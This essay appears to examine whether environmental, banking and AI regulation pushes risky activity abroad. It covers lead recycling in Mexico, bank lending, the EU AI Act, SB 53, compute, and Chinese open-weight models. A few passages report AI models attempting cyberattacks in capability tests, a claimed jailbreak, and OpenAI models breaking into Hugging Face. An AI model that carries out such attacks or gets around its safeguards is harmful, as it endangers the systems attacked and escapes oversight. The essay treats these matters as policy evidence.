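*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, provides the best evidence on the harm itself by following used car batteries from the United States to Mexico. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Most of the affected US plants recycled lead-acid batteries, and that industry supplied about 90% of US refined lead.

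The rule reduced lead pollution at home. At air monitors within two miles of plants where lead had been above the new limit, concentrations fell by 44% of their earlier level relative to monitors where the limit changed nothing. Some of this improvement came from plants producing less. Ten of the 15 battery recyclers operating in 2007 were still open at the end of 2014, and lead output from recycling had fallen by 13%.

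Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. A statistical test places the turning point between May and August 2009, a few months after the rule took effect. Value added at Mexican battery recyclers grew by 62% between 2003 and 2008, more slowly than in similar metal industries. Between 2008 and 2013 it grew by 243%, while the average for those industries fell by 2%, so a general boom in Mexican metalworking can't explain the growth.

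To measure the damage, Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After 2009, the share born under 2.5 kilograms rose two percentage points near the plants relative to the areas farther out. The starting level was 9.5%.

The whole effect came from hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poorer families outside the social security system. In these hospitals, the share rose 4.8 percentage points from 12.8%, even when the comparison covered only mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. Private hospitals and other public ones showed no significant change.

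These effects are large compared with those in an earlier American study that Tanaka and colleagues cite, which found an increase of only 0.2 points within a mile of newly opened industrial plants. They suggest the difference arises because battery recyclers release unusually large amounts of an unusually toxic metal, and because the mothers affected had little access to good care. That is plausible, but nobody was systematically measuring lead in the air outside Mexico City, so they had to infer the link between plants and birthweights from distance and timing. The Mexican output figures also come from censuses five years apart. Both gaps make the Mexican evidence weaker than the American half of the study, though exports, output and birthweights all changed in the direction we would expect from leakage.

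The study can't show whether total harm rose, because Tanaka and colleagues didn't measure how much American babies gained. Two earlier studies suggest the gain was small, but neither looked at airborne lead specifically. The families near the affected US plants were also poor, so they may have gained more than those studies imply. Mexico's official limit was the one the United States had used until 2009. If Mexican plants complied with it as well as American plants once had, q would be about equal to r, and the move couldn't have raised total emissions. The birthweight results are a reason to doubt that Mexican plants complied that well.

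The World Bank's 2020 *World Development Report* concluded that strict environmental rules hadn't caused large relocations to countries with weaker standards. A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites in his argument against deregulation, is among several that found some effects on trade and investment but little direct evidence that polluting production had moved from rich to poor countries. Tanaka and colleagues offer their battery case as a counterexample to the World Bank's conclusion, but the two findings are compatible, since a small average effect across industries can hide a serious effect in one of them.

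### Banks that take their risks abroad

Banking is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because money and software both cross borders easily. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found strong evidence that banks moved funds to markets with fewer regulations. However, these flows don't show what the banks did with the money.

Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat’s away the mice will play*, studied lending using data on 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where banks from Austria, Italy, Sweden and other rich countries own most of the banking industry. In the Czech Republic, for example, some towns are served mainly by a bank with a Belgian parent and others by one with an Austrian parent. Both banks operate under the same Czech rules, so if risky firms get loans more easily in the Belgian bank's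 towns, the reason may be a difference between Belgian and Austrian regulation.

Ongena and colleagues found that banks lent more readily to risky firms abroad when their home country restricted their other activities, such as trading securities or selling insurance. Higher capital requirements (the minimum funding a bank must have to absorb losses) at home had a similar but weaker effect. Both effects were stronger where the home supervisor was less effective.

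Strict rules don't explain the whole result, because banks also took more risk abroad when looser rules made their home market easier to enter. Both strict rules and easier entry may reduce a bank's profits at home. Ongena and colleagues suggest that banks with lower profits seek risk elsewhere, but they didn't test this. If they're right, the amount of risk a rule pushes abroad would depend on its total cost to the company, and a cheap safety rule would push little.

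The evidence is also less direct than the battery study's. The researchers knew which banks had branches in a town but not which bank had refused a loan. They compared banks under different home rules and didn't follow the same banks before and after a rule change. *Does Regulation at Home Affect Bank Risk-Taking Abroad?* (Popov 2012) concludes only that curbing risk in one market "may simply push banks to reallocate risk abroad", and the data support little more than that. The findings don't show that total risk rose, since the same rules may have made lending safer at home.

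None of these banks moved its head office. They took the extra risk through foreign subsidiaries they already had, so a count of companies leaving the regulated country would not have shown this shift.

### Lenders across the street

In Britain, leakage happened without any activity leaving the country. Between 1998 and 2007 the Financial Services Authority, then the bank regulator, set a separate capital requirement for each British bank and each British subsidiary of a foreign bank. The requirements ranged from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets and averaged about 11%. A foreign bank's British branch is legally part of the parent bank, so the regulator in the parent's home country set the branch's requirement, usually at 8%.

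*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) uses this arrangement to compare 104 regulated banks with 173 foreign branches. The regulator based its decisions mostly on how well a bank was organised and how it reported, and hardly at all on its recent lending, so changes in the requirements can be treated as something close to an experiment. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its growth in lending to businesses outside finance fell by 5.7 to 8 points.

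For every 1% by which tighter requirements cut the growth of regulated banks' lending, growth in lending by competing foreign branches rose by about 3%. But the average branch's quarterly lending was only £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, though there were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks. Adjusting for these differences in size and number (3 × 0.63/9.5 × 173/104) gives a leakage rate of about one-third.

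Aiyar and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because companies could also borrow directly from banks abroad or issue bonds. They expect those routes to matter less, since a lender needs local knowledge to judge most borrowers. The figure may not apply to a rule that affected every bank at once, because in their data a single bank often faced a higher requirement than its rivals, so its customers could more easily borrow elsewhere.

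With a leakage rate of one-third, the rule still removed about two-thirds of the lending it was meant to remove. Under the earlier formula, a paperwork rule with that leakage rate would raise total harm only if each unit of leaked activity became more than three times as harmful. The branches' capital requirement was 8%, against an average of 11% for the regulated banks, which doesn't suggest a threefold difference in harm. The study didn't measure harm, though, and a capital ratio is not a measure of it.

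Early results from the same researchers also suggest that some banking groups with both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch in Britain moved loans from one to the other. This leakage was larger than the leakage between unrelated banks. A group can move a loan between its own entities without new staff, offices or customers, so a rule that depends on legal form encourages such moves. An AI company with several subsidiaries could try something similar if a law counted each one's revenue or computing separately.

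### What made the activity easy to move

Transport was cheap in these cases. Recyclers can truck used batteries to a smelter and sell the lead almost anywhere, and loans need no shipping. The industries with the highest pollution control costs tend to be the hardest to move, according to work by Ederington, Levinson and Minier that Tanaka and colleagues cite. A mine, for example, has to stay near its ore. Battery recycling was unusual because it combined high control costs with materials that are easy to transport.

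Activity also moves more easily when a producer has less fixed capital to leave behind or rebuild. A foreign bank's London branch needed only to lend more. A smelter is a larger commitment, but upgrading an old American one was expensive, so its owner had less to lose by closing it. Battery exports took off within months, far faster than anyone could plan and build a new smelter, which suggests that Mexican recyclers also had spare capacity.

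These rules left room for activity to shift. The lead limit applied to the air around American plants but did not restrict where recyclers could process American batteries. The capital requirements depended on a bank's legal status, so they did not cover other lenders to the same British companies. A rule that applied based on where the product was sold, as the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models do, would have been harder to avoid in this way.

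Each activity could also move to existing businesses that the stricter rules didn't cover. Mexico had 11 battery recyclers operating in 2008, a weaker limit, and an agreement with the United States that allowed trade in hazardous waste. The United States had such agreements only with Mexico and Canada, so in practice Mexico was the only poorer country where American firms could legally send the batteries. The foreign branches in London already lent to the same industries as the regulated banks, and made at least 40% of the loans in four sectors.

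Compliance costs were a poor predictor of whether activity would move. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new lead limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants together, or about $9 for each tonne of lead the industry produced, when lead sold for well over $1,000 a tonne. A third of the plants closed nonetheless, though the estimate may have been too low, especially for older plants, and areas that broke the limit faced further restrictions. Trade also shifted in Levinson and Taylor's data, where pollution control costs averaged only 1.2% of value added.

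This weakens the argument that compliance, at about 1.5% of the cost of a large training run, is too cheap to drive developers abroad. Where production can move easily, a small difference in cost can be enough. Whether AI development can move that easily depends on things like chips, electricity and skilled staff, which are much harder to move than used batteries.

Host countries can also respond to the harm. Reports and press coverage made Mexicans more aware of the danger from recycling plants, and a Mexican rule on smelter emissions took effect in January 2015. The effect on birthweight seems to have shrunk slightly between 2010 and 2015, and Tanaka and colleagues think public pressure may partly explain this. But the rule came six years after the American one, and battery imports kept growing for most of that time.

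## Whether frontier AI development moves to escape rules

Used batteries moved easily because the rules stopped at a border, and business loans did because the rules covered only one kind of lender. Whether a frontier laboratory can avoid its rules in a similar way depends on what those rules apply to.

### European duties follow the customer

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to any developer that sells them in Europe, so a laboratory that moved from Paris to Texas would still have to meet them if it kept selling there. It would also have to appoint an authorised representative, which the Act requires only of non-EU developers (CEPS, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, 2026).

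The duties also apply during development. *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that they cover a model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. A company that trains a model in Texas and plans to sell it in Europe therefore has European duties before the model is ready to sell.

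Enforcing these rules abroad is harder. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek after its launch in January 2025, according to CEPS, and Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours. The model's weights stayed on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. The EU AI Act gives regulators strong leverage over a company that wants European contracts and revenue, but much less over one that releases model weights and earns nothing in Europe.

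### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies when a model is sold can also fail to cover the period before the sale, when only the laboratory's own staff use the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the best public ones.

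The issue became pressing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. In September, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the AI Act exempts models used only internally.

The argument depends on a distinction between models and systems. A system, such as a coding agent, is a model combined with the tools and interface that let it do things. The Act covers a system once a company puts it into service, including for the company's own use in the Union. It covers a general-purpose model only once the company places it on the market, so a literal reading leaves out a model that only employees use.

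Pistillo argues that models a laboratory uses internally can count as placed on the market under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital applies when a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service. Laboratories usually do this with the models they use themselves, because engineers get little use from a model that can't read or run code. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

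Other parts of the Act limit its reach. Recital 97 exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, so this exemption may not help a laboratory much. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service.

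Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a shorter version of Pistillo's argument, reads this exemption narrowly. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers build to study how misbehaviour arises, but not one that helps develop a product. Apollo Research concedes that the Commission could read it more broadly, and neither the text nor the guidelines settle which reading is correct.

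Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act applies only if there is some link to Europe. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco builds a research agent on an unreleased model. If engineers in its Dublin office use the agent, the laboratory has put a system into service for its own use in the Union. If only the San Francisco staff use it but they send the results to Dublin, the Act may still apply, because it covers systems whose output people use in the Union. If neither the agent nor its results reach Dublin, the Act probably doesn't apply until the company decides to sell the model in Europe.

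The broad reading would extend the Act to some of the riskiest work, but would give laboratories a reason to keep that work away from their European staff. A company can cut its European office off from a project much more easily than it can give up its European customers. This is a milder version of Siegmann and Anderljung's warning that a European law on research itself would drive research out of Europe.

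### California's hold

SB 53 is clearer about internal use because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models. Its two main tests for coverage are training compute and revenue, neither of which changes when a company moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin.

A state needs some connection to a company to regulate it, and for a laboratory that has left California, the most obvious one is its business there. To be confident of escaping the law, the laboratory would have to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices. California's power over work done entirely elsewhere is less certain, because American courts limit how far a state can regulate conduct outside its borders. A company that trained and used a model only in Nevada, and sold a weaker one in California, would have a better argument against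 the state than if it sold the Nevada model in California.

| What the rule attaches to | Example | What a laboratory would have to give up to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a model in the territory | The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Its customers there |
| Use by staff in the territory | The broad reading of the AI Act for internal models | Its staff there, or their access to the model |
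| The developer's compute and revenue, plus business in the state | SB 53 | Its offices and customers in the state |
| Training on computers in the territory | A licence for large training runs, which neither law requires | Only its use of those computers |

### What a laboratory would have to move

Computing is the most concentrated input. In 2025, about three-quarters of the world's performance from clusters of GPUs (the chips developers use to train and run models) was in the United States and about 15% was in China, according to data from the research group Epoch AI reported in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* puts Europe's share at 5–6%, so the United States has 12 to 15 times as much.

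Access to rented chips is more widely spread. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found cloud regions with GPUs in 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A developer can rent some chips in many places, but half of the regions probably hold only about a tenth of the capacity, and many of them have chips better suited to running models than to training them.

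A newcomer would also face rising costs. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country trying to host a frontier laboratory would face costs 8 to 43 times as high after three years as when it started.

Electricity prices influence where companies build data centres, and electricity costs far more than compliance. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts and use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour would therefore change its annual bill by about $12 million, roughly eight times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a 10^26 FLOP model. Moving a cluster to get cheaper power doesn't change a developer's duties under SB 53 or the AI Act.

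Staff can move more easily than data centres and can run a training job from another continent. But a laboratory needs many people who are hard to replace. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Europe has an acute shortage of advanced AI engineers, so a laboratory that moved there would have to persuade most of its staff to come too. Researchers can also leave one at a time, and this slow relocation would not show up as a change of company address.

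Capital crosses borders most easily, yet Europe attracts only 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Investors probably favour other places more for their customers, computing power and chance of a large return than to avoid documentation duties, most of which didn't yet apply.

A laboratory that relocates to escape EU rules will still want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million consumers. Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026) argue in *Europe's AI Strategy* that the business model of American AI laboratories depends on the European market. If so, European law is hard to escape by moving, because the laboratories most able to move also most need European revenue.

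### Training that did move

Chinese developers have reportedly trained models in data centres outside China because American export controls prevent them from buying the best chips at home. This is the clearest sign that frontier training can move abroad when a constraint is severe enough.

Other efforts to get around the controls also show this pressure. Gomes cites research by Sastry and colleagues that lists smuggling, chips the controls don't cover and access to cloud computing as the short-term options. By December 2025, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, a fifth of the number The Future Society attributed to GPT-4.

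Some developers replace the restricted input instead of moving. *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei chips.

Export controls are an imperfect comparison for safety rules. An export control takes away something developers need for training, while a documentation rule adds perhaps 1.5% to the cost of a large training run. The Chinese companies also moved to get that resource, not to avoid inspection. They moved only their computing and kept their headquarters, most of their staff and their main market in China, so the Chinese government could still regulate them.

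The Chinese example is therefore a better warning about rules that governments haven't yet adopted. If a country required a licence for every large training run on its soil, developers could rent chips abroad without moving anything else. A law that applied to developers wherever they trained would remove that option. Laws that cap certain kinds of research would be a harder test of whether development moves than today's documentation duties, because a cap can stop work however much a developer spends on compliance.

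### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government gave AI laboratories a reason to consider moving towards a regulated market. Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos with only a few large organisations because of its hacking ability, then publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Three days later, according to CEPS, the government had both models taken offline, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards).

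Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

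The government later lifted the restrictions, Huxiu reports, but European leaders had already reacted. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that an overnight shut-off would hurt AI companies as well as their European customers. By 30 June, Austria was urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*).

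Austria's proposal runs against the usual claim that stricter rules drive AI laboratories abroad. Europe has heavier documentation duties than the United States, yet an EU government thought Anthropic might want to move there. Europe couldn't promise Anthropic complete safety from government intervention, because the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. But it could offer published duties, with powers and penalties that a company can plan for. A laboratory might well prefer a known cost of a few million euros a year to a small chance of suddenly losing its best products.

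Moving to Europe would still be difficult. Anthropic would need a great deal of computing power, and Europe has about a twentieth of the world's supply. Under an order like June's, it would also need an American licence before its European staff could work on the restricted models, so the controls that make a move attractive would also obstruct it. The controls could still push individual researchers to leave, because the order also covered foreign nationals at American laboratories. The proposal shows what one government wanted, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was considering it.

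Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues think Europeans worry too much about losing access, because American laboratories need their money. That is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory would choose to cut Europe off. It is less reassuring about events like the June shutdown, which Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its European customers did not prevent.

### Users who switch without anyone moving

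Leakage can also happen without any developer relocating, when developers outside a regime take users from developers inside it. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious candidate for this kind of leakage.

Huxiu describes European companies turning to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built the Qwen models into its software for managing industrial products. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, reported in July 2026 that eight Chinese models appeared on the leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, with GLM-5.2 in fourth place. OpenRouter's customers come from many countries and often choose models by price, so its leaderboard is a poor measure of what large European companies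 use.

The main Chinese model developers stayed out of Europe's voluntary codes. By the end of July 2026, around 190 organisations had signed the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers the labelling of AI output. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Lenovo signed as a company that uses AI systems, but Huxiu reports that none of the Chinese model developers did.

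This transparency code is separate from the general-purpose AI code, which contains the safety duties. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the general-purpose code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't joined the general-purpose code either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

A company that doesn't sign a code may still have the safeguards in place, because the legal duties apply either way. The European Commission promises signatories of the transparency code simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement, wherever they are based. Those benefits matter less to a company that expects little contact with European regulators.

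Huxiu's article suggests, as a possible explanation, that Chinese developers may also be wary of their own government. Signing the code and promoting open weights in Europe could encourage Beijing to restrict exports of advanced models, though developers that don't sign face case-by-case scrutiny in Europe.

There is little reason to think European safety rules caused the shift. Huxiu attributes it mainly to price and the fear of another American shutdown. Floxy pays about €8 for every €100 it would have paid for the old model, so removing a few euros of compliance cost from the old price wouldn't have changed its decision. GovAI also counted no late or missing releases in early 2026, so a lack of access to American models was mostly not why European customers turned to Chinese ones.

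Uneven enforcement could still add to the shift toward Chinese models later. If the Commission makes American developers spend heavily on testing while Chinese developers ignore the same duties, American models will cost more or arrive later. Stricter American rules could also add to the shift without any laboratory leaving, because cloud companies that found it too hard to train their own frontier models could host Chinese ones instead.

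Whether such a shift increases danger depends on how much harm each use of the replacement does, which is q in the leakage formula. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, provides some evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
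|---|---|---|
| Recent flaws in a browser engine on which the model could run code of its own choosing | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly less capable, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't compare what an ordinary customer could do with each model. In normal use, Kimi K3 could be more dangerous despite being less capable, because anyone who downloads open weights can remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer can't see. A company that runs a closed service can update its safeguards and may cut off customers who misuse it.

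Gomes argues from this kind of displacement that restricting open models pushes people from auditable services towards ones that nobody can audit. The argument is plausible, but the paper's survey evidence comes mostly from employees using AI tools that their employers had banned, and those employees weren't avoiding a safety regulator.

European law keeps some control when a company downloads a Chinese model. Yao and Huang, in *Europe's AI 'awakening moment'*, point out that such a model runs on European hardware under European law and nobody abroad can revoke it. The company that builds a chatbot on it must still meet the Act's transparency duties. But if the original developer supplies no evaluation results or records, the European company must do its own testing or go without. CEPS proposes closing part of this gap by placing duties on the platforms that distribute the files, such as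 Hugging Face and GitHub. Copies would still circulate elsewhere, though most businesses would probably use the main platforms.

Fewer Chinese models may also reach European users even if Europe does nothing to restrict them. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that China has considered keeping its most sensitive models at home. Semafor's *European tech leaders more worried about US than China* describes European countries as unlikely to embrace Chinese models, even though their main worry is dependence on the United States. This distrust matters most for governments, hospitals and power companies, and may matter much less to a start-up trying to cut its bills.

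### Threats to leave

Companies can influence rules by talking about moving. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe firms that play governments against each other to shape or evade regulation. They argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the GDPR, and that the French developer Mistral has partly shifted European AI policy towards its own interests. When one government relaxes its rules, other governments have more to lose by keeping theirs.

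Skeptics usually reply that AI companies' threats to leave are bargaining. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later, he wrote that it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI argued that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it focused on a model's size and cost instead of how people would use it. He signed SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI published a framework to comply with it.

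Laboratories already spend more to stay where they are, which supports this reply. On The Future Society's figures, a laboratory that spends €41 million on staff would save about €20 million by hiring them in Europe at half the pay. That is about 14 times the estimated compliance cost of a 10^26 FLOP model. Laboratories that turn down savings of that size are unlikely to leave California to avoid compliance costs.

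The calculation covers only today's costs. A six-month wait for approval or a ban on some kind of research could cost a laboratory far more than €20 million, which would make a threat to leave more believable. Companies could also keep their headquarters in place and open their next research office elsewhere, which costs much less than moving everyone.

None of the departures that Lancieri and colleagues mention involved a laboratory moving its research to escape a safety rule. Their account of capture doesn't depend on such a case. Legislators can't see a company's real costs, so talk of relocation may lead them to soften a safety bill even if the company would never have moved.

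## How common rules change the costs and the incentive to move

The claims that compliance rules concentrate development and push risky work abroad both depend on differences between countries' rules. Each additional jurisdiction that requires its own documents adds a fixed cost, which is hardest on small developers, and each jurisdiction without rules gives developers somewhere to move. A company can easily threaten to leave a country that regulates alone, because it can always point to countries that haven't.

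Common rules could reduce both compliance costs and the movement of risky work abroad, but at different speeds. Paperwork costs fall each time another jurisdiction joins, but until every plausible host has joined, a laboratory can still move to avoid the rules. If nine of the ten countries able to host a frontier laboratory shared one rulebook, developers would save on paperwork in all nine, and a laboratory determined to avoid the rules could still move to the tenth.

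### Ways to share a rule

Under harmonisation, jurisdictions adopt the same rule, so a developer can use one compliance file in all of them. Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction keeps its own rule but accepts the others' tests or approvals. A border condition restricts which products may enter a market, based on the rules they were made under.

Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, distinguish two forms of mutual recognition. In the stronger form, a product that meets any member's standard may be sold in all of them. Firms then choose the standard that is cheapest to meet, so the effect is much like harmonising down to the weakest. If California accepted any other state's safety framework, developers would favour the state with the least demanding one. In the weaker form, a country keeps its own standard but lets another country's laboratories certify products against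 it, which reduces testing costs without lowering the standard.

The European Union first tried the stronger form, but members with strict rules could refuse products made under weaker rules on health or safety grounds. The EU therefore harmonised most of the important product areas instead, usually close to the level of its strictest members. This kind of harmonisation can reduce the number of files but make each one more expensive.

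Suppose three jurisdictions each require a safety file that costs €300,000 a year, and developers keep 20% of their sales as operating profit, as in the earlier five-firm market. The last column shows a shared file that costs €450,000 because the three jurisdictions agreed on the strictest version.

| Developer | Operating profit before compliance | Three separate files | One shared file at €300,000 | One shared file at €450,000 |
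|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, selling €1 million in each market | €0.6 million | Loses €0.1 million in each market, so sells in none | €0.3 million | €0.15 million |
| Large, selling €1 billion in each market | €600 million | €599.1 million | €599.7 million | €599.55 million |
| Local, selling €1.6 million in one market | €0.32 million | €0.02 million (needs one file) | €0.02 million | Leaves |

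The small and the large developer would each save €600,000 if they could use one €300,000 file in all three markets. The saving would matter little to the large developer, but it would let the small one sell in three markets instead of none. The local developer would gain nothing, because it needs only one file, and the stricter version would put it out of business.

Sharing also reduces the incentive to withhold a product from a single market. A developer with separate files saves €300,000 by dropping one market, but a developer with a shared file saves nothing unless it drops all three.

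### Which exporters gained from common standards

Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, studied the mildest form of harmonisation, in which several national bodies adopt identical voluntary standards, such as those for screw threads or mobile phone networks. They tracked product-level trade among 20 industrialised countries and several large emerging ones from 1995 to 2014. On average, a newly harmonised standard raised trade in the products it covered by 0.59%. Because such standards are so frequent, they account for up to 13% of the growth in global trade, about five times the contribution of tariff cuts.

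In French customs records, only the largest quarter of exporters gained from harmonisation, by 1.1%, and it had no significant effect on the number of firms exporting. Schmidt and Steingress attribute this to the cost of adopting a standard, which only large firms find worth paying. They couldn't see which firms had adopted one, so this explanation depends on their model.

In the 1990s the EU began replacing its own electrical standards with international ones. *Product Standards Harmonization and Firm Heterogeneity in International Trade* (Reyes, 2010) found that the average share of purely European standards across 35 industries fell from 54% in 1992 to 38% in 2002. Over the first five of those years, the number of US electronics manufacturers exporting to the EU rose from 2,722 to 3,108.

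That 14% increase is weak evidence by itself, because the number of firms that exported only to other places grew by 32%. The comparison between industries is better evidence: firms were more likely to start exporting to the EU in industries where harmonisation had gone further, while tariff changes made no difference to entry. The effect was strongest for firms that already sold to developing countries, which Reyes assumes mostly used the international standards. The newcomers were smaller and less productive than the firms already selling in Europe, whose sales fell as harmonisation advanced, probably because they faced more competition.

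These two results are compatible. European law already required electrical goods to be safe, and harmonisation removed a duplicate cost that had kept smaller firms out. Adopting a voluntary standard is an extra investment, so firms that can't afford it carry on as before. Safety documentation is compulsory for the developers it covers, so Reyes's case is the closer comparison. The manufacturers he studied could prove compliance without following the European standards, as Meta can by staying outside the Code of Practice, but anecdotal evidence suggested that this was too expensive for most exporters.

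Fernandes, Lefebvre and Rocha (2021), in *Heterogeneous Impacts of SPS and TBT Regulations*, used customs records from Chile, Colombia and Peru for 1996 to 2015 to study the effects of trade agreements with terms on food safety rules or technical regulations. Smaller exporters gained most. In a chapter summarising the work, they report that the fullest set of food safety terms raised smaller firms' food exports by 26% and had no significant effect on larger firms. For technical regulations, the increases were 40% for smaller firms and about 10% for larger ones.

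Common rules can't explain all of this gain. Of the three countries' 38 agreements, 22 harmonised food safety rules and five provided for their mutual recognition, but only one harmonised or mutually recognised technical regulations. Terms that required governments to publish their rules, and the evidence behind them, also favoured smaller firms. Some of the gain therefore probably came from firms knowing what foreign regulators wanted. Governments can agree to publish their rules much more easily than they can agree on a common standard.

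Neri-Lainé, Orefice and Ruta (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Deep Trade Agreements and Heterogeneous Firms' Exports*, using data from 31 developing countries. Each additional enforceable policy area in a trade agreement raised large firms' exports by 0.4% to 0.6% and cut small firms' exports by 0.4% to 0.5%. The policy areas they counted include investment, competition policy and intellectual property as well as standards, and they note that particular terms may still help small firms. Their result suggests that an AI agreement covering more than paperwork could hurt small developers. For example, if a treaty also opened markets to foreign cloud companies, small developers could lose more to the added competition than they saved on documents.

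### Developers outside the bloc

Chen and Mattoo measured how common rules within a region affected trade both inside it and with outside countries, using data on manufacturing trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. A harmonisation directive raised trade between participating countries by 32% on average. Imports from developed countries outside the region rose by 34%, since their firms could also serve the whole region with one version of a product. Imports from developing countries outside it fell by 16%.

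The losses came from members that had to raise their standards. Developing countries' exports to those members fell by 22%, while their exports to members with already strict standards rose by 5%. The local developer in the table is in a similar position to the exporters that lost sales, because the common rule costs more than the one it had been meeting.

The effect of mutual recognition on countries outside an agreement depended on whether it had rules of origin, which reserve the benefit for goods made in member countries. Imports from outside countries fell by 38% under agreements with these rules and rose under agreements without them. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand had such rules, while its agreements with the United States and Canada did not.

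The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. When Chen and Mattoo allowed for pairs of countries growing closer for other reasons, the average gain to all outsiders from harmonisation fell from about 10% to 5%, but none of the effects of harmonisation or mutual recognition changed sign.

A British or Korean developer would therefore probably gain if Europe and the American states agreed on one documentation file. It is less clear whether a Kenyan developer would. Chen and Mattoo think firms in poorer countries lost partly because stricter standards raised their unit costs more. That reason is weaker here because documentation is mostly a fixed cost. Access to qualified evaluators is likely to matter more.

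Poorer countries also have little say in the rules. *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards*, an interview with the Bank's authors published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reports that low-income countries sit on 7% of the technical committees of ISO, the international standards organisation, compared with 84% for high-income countries. CSIS finds that the Global South is also missing from frontier AI rulemaking.

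The trade evidence suggests that outsiders should ask a bloc to accept evaluations by any qualified laboratory, wherever the developer is based. An outside developer could then submit one evaluation for the whole bloc, as developers inside it do. If the bloc accepts only evaluations of its members' own companies, the outsider's costs stay the same while its rivals' costs fall.

### How far the AI laws ask for the same documents

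CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI up to June 2026, including six state bills, the European Code of Practice and the commitments that 20 companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The frameworks differ mostly in scope and procedure, as shown by a comparison of three of them based on CSIS and on Kodama and Chen.

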